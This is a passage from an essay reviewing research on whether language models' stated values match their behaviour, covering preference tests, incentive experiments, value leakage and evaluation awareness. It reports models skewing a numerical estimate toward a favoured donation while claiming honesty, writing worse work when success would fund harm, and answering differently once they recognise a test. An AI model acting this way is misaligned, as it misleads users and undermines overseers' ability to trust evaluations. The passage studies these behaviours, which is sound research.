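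In the last row, a model's sorting was more stereotyped under settings where it stated a stronger intention to sort words without bias. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this with people who try hard to suppress a bias and end up showing it. Whatever the cause, the relationship is stable, so an auditor who trusted the stated intention would be consistently misled.

### Stated and revealed preferences

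Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied this distinction to language models by asking a general question and then posing specific cases. They found frequent mismatches, but several of their examples show that the questions themselves can easily create a mismatch.

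One general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the specific case, the model is told that it is Peter and asked which of two women he likes. A model could answer that most people care more about looks and, without contradiction, have Peter choose the richer woman. Another general question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs. In the specific case, the model has to complete a sentence about a nurse with "she" or "he". There is no neutral option, so the model has to pick a gendered pronoun even if it answered that models should avoid stereotypes.

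Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how much the answer options matter. They asked 24 models which of two values was more important, drawing on 16 values such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. To measure revealed preferences, they had the models choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where the values conflicted. They ranked the values by each method and correlated the two rankings. They then repeated this with two more answer options, "equal preference" and "depends", and left those answers out of the rankings.

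- When both parts forced a choice, the correlations varied widely. For Llama 3.1 405B the figure was about 0.2.
- When only the stated part allowed neutral answers, the correlations rose markedly, to about 0.7 for the same model.
- When both parts allowed neutral answers, the correlations fell to around zero or below for many models.

The rise makes sense, because a neutral option keeps arbitrary choices out of the stated ranking and leaves the comparisons where the model has a clear preference. In every model, at least 48% of the stated answers were neutral, so many of the forced choices did not reflect a clear preference.

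The fall is harder to interpret, because it may only mean that too few choices remained. If a model answers "depends" in 98% of the dilemmas, only 60 decisions are left to rank 16 values, which form 120 pairs. A correlation based on so little data is almost no evidence of whether the model acts on its values. "Depends" is also a good answer to a general question about truthfulness and privacy. If values are weights on considerations, a model that gives truthfulness more weight should still protect privacy when a small lie would prevent a serious intrusion.

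A researcher free to choose among the three procedures could report strong agreement, weak agreement or none. The middle procedure is the best justified, but researchers should commit to it before they see the results.

Incentives can also widen the gap. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much weight models gave to a partner's payoff and to the environment, once from standard one-off choices designed to measure generosity and once from strategic games. Both weights were higher in the one-off choices.

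### Whether preferred outcomes lead to better work

If the utilities that researchers fit to a model's choices represent what the model wants, they might also affect how hard it works. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, by Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman, tests this with the seven models whose utilities had predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices.

The models wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese to English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For every task, a model wrote one entry for an outcome it had ranked in the top third and another for an outcome it had ranked in the bottom third. Three language models then judged which entry was better, seeing the pair in both orders but not the promised outcomes.

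Across 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

A null result like this could mean that the models can't vary their effort or that the judges can't detect it. Zhou and Ackerman ruled out both with other changes to the prompt:

| Comparison | Share of wins for the first entry |
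|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do well against no urging | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when urged to, and the judges noticed the improvement. The models' entries for preferred outcomes were no better than the ordinary entries written without urging, so they weren't already doing their best. Larger gaps in utility had no more effect than small ones, and even the promise of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. Small differences between the options therefore probably don't explain the lack of effect, although both options involved saving lives in three of the four sets of outcomes.

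This is strong evidence that the fitted utilities don't work as incentives in these tasks. Consequences can still affect a model's work, since the models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful.

### Advice, refusals and small favours

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found a much closer link between preferences and some kinds of behaviour. They had five frontier models compare 72 possible donation recipients in pairs, and fitted a score for each recipient. When the models ranked 36 of the recipients directly, the order was nearly the same, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models which of two recipients a user should donate to, and the models' advice correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98.

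These figures are impressive but not very surprising. Asking a model which organisation it prefers is nearly the same question as asking which one deserves a donation, so the result is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity. The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

The refusals are better evidence, because refusing is less like stating a preference. The models often declined to choose, and the researchers counted how many attempts it took to get an answer. All five models refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Controversy could also explain this pattern, if models both rank controversial organisations low and avoid giving advice about them.

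When the researchers told the models that correct answers would earn money for a recipient, the effects nearly vanished. On yes-or-no reading questions, two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse and two showed no clear difference. The largest effect was less than one percentage point. On longer tasks, which required web searches or breaking into practice computer systems, the researchers found no significant effect, but they tested only ten recipients and could have missed a small effect.

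Slama and colleagues offer two explanations. Training models to be helpful may lead them to do their best whoever benefits, or the preferences may be learned associations too shallow to drive behaviour. If the first is right, the models would resemble a good surgeon who operates just as carefully on a patient she dislikes. Her equal care expresses a value rather than the lack of one. The harmful outcomes in the writing competition show that the models' even-handedness has limits.

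Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, looked for preferences in responses where the user had asked the model to leave them out. They asked models to rate how much they liked various leisure activities and, in a separate conversation, to pick one of two activities at random for a user. In the GPT and Gemini models and some of the Claude models, the supposedly random picks favoured the activities the model had rated higher. This is a stronger result than the one on donation advice because the request didn't call for a preference.

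In another of their tasks, the user asked for the number of spots on all living giraffes and promised to donate to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the estimate exceeded a threshold. In one run, the good cause would receive the donation if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, repeatedly saying that its estimate was honest. In an exploratory experiment, the researchers also found that models tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

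The results may differ from those of the writing competition because the preferences are of a different kind. The giraffe task and the harmful outcomes both contrast something good or neutral with something bad, whereas the utilities mostly ranked one good outcome above another. Models may act on a broad distinction between help and harm without acting on the finer ranking. The money transfer doesn't fit this explanation neatly, but in that task the work benefits the recipient directly rather than through a contest and a sponsor.

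### No value, or a bad measure

When two measures of a value disagree, either the model lacks the value or at least one of the measures is poor. The correlation alone doesn't show which is true. It helps to know how reliable each measure is, whether each can detect a known difference, and what a third measure shows.

Zhou and Ackerman's experiment does well by these standards. The utilities predicted new choices, and the judges detected the effect of urging, so both measures were working. Most likely, a ranking of outcomes and a motive to bring them about are separate in these models. Contreras had several other measures, and people and model judges agreed moderately well about how the models behaved. Only self-report disagreed with the other measures, so the failure is probably in the self-reports. Jung and colleagues had only one questionnaire and one task for each construct, which leaves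 both readings open.

A more direct check would be to train copies of one model to be more or less cautious, confirm the differences in ordinary use, and see which measures rank the copies correctly. A questionnaire that failed this test would be a bad measure of caution, so we could not use its disagreement with behaviour to judge whether the original model was cautious.

Even a real gap between stated values and choices doesn't necessarily mean that the values are absent. A woman may sincerely think that famine relief matters more than opera and still spend more on opera tickets. We credit her with the value partly because she tends to respond when someone points out the mismatch, perhaps by feeling embarrassed or making a donation. Mahajan and colleagues tried something similar by showing each model its own stated ranking of values while it resolved the dilemmas. This rarely brought the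 model's choices closer to its ranking, and it moved the Claude models' choices further away. That makes it harder to treat the stated rankings as principles that the models hold but sometimes fail to apply.

Someone who attributes values to a model within a particular context could accept the gap between its questionnaire answers and its letters, since filling in a questionnaire and writing a letter are different contexts. This is reasonable if one set of letters predicts the next, but they would have to concede that the questionnaire answers don't predict the letters.

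### Whether a model should ignore being tested

A questionnaire looks more like a test than a request for a reference letter does. If models answer differently when they recognise a test, that alone could make their questionnaire answers differ from their behaviour in ordinary tasks. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, Claude 3 and other models gave more socially desirable answers once they had seen enough items to infer that someone was assessing them.

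Recent models can often tell when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes on the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. In every model, the best probe scored a random test prompt above a random ordinary prompt more than 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. This awareness can also show up in what a model writes. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), a character the researchers had specified as wary of exploitation asked whether the evaluator was cataloguing its ethical framework. This is an anecdote, since each character answered all the questions only once, in one long conversation, but it suggests that awareness may depend on the persona as well as the model.

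A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reviews the evidence, which is mixed. Some models shift towards what they infer their trainers want when they judge that someone is observing them. But in a 2025 study of 25 models, compliance differed by more than 1% in only five, and a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues found that awareness that a model states has little effect on its behaviour.

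Whether a model should ignore a test depends on what being tested implies. It may imply that someone is watching, which is no reason to be more honest or less biased. If a model wrote better letters for women only when it expected an inspection, that would count against attributing fairness to it, just as it would for an employer. In this respect, awareness of a test should be treated like a meaning-preserving change.

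In a test, the scenario may also be entirely fictional, which can be a good reason to act differently, as with the villain's threats to fictional recipients. A model that behaves worse in an obvious fiction may have the same values as one that doesn't, and a model that behaves well there may not have taken the stakes seriously. The change then counts as one that alters the model's reasons for acting, and the result is weak evidence of what the model would do if people could get hurt.

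Most tests suggest to a model both that evaluators will read its answer and that the consequences aren't real, which makes it hard to tell which of these affects the answer. Researchers could separate them by telling the model in some runs that evaluators will read its answer and in others that nobody will, while keeping the consequences real in both. They could then hold the audience constant and vary whether the consequences are real. A fair or honest model should give the same answers whether or not evaluators will read them, but it may change some when the consequences aren't real. Models that have learned to suspect a test may not believe either instruction, though.
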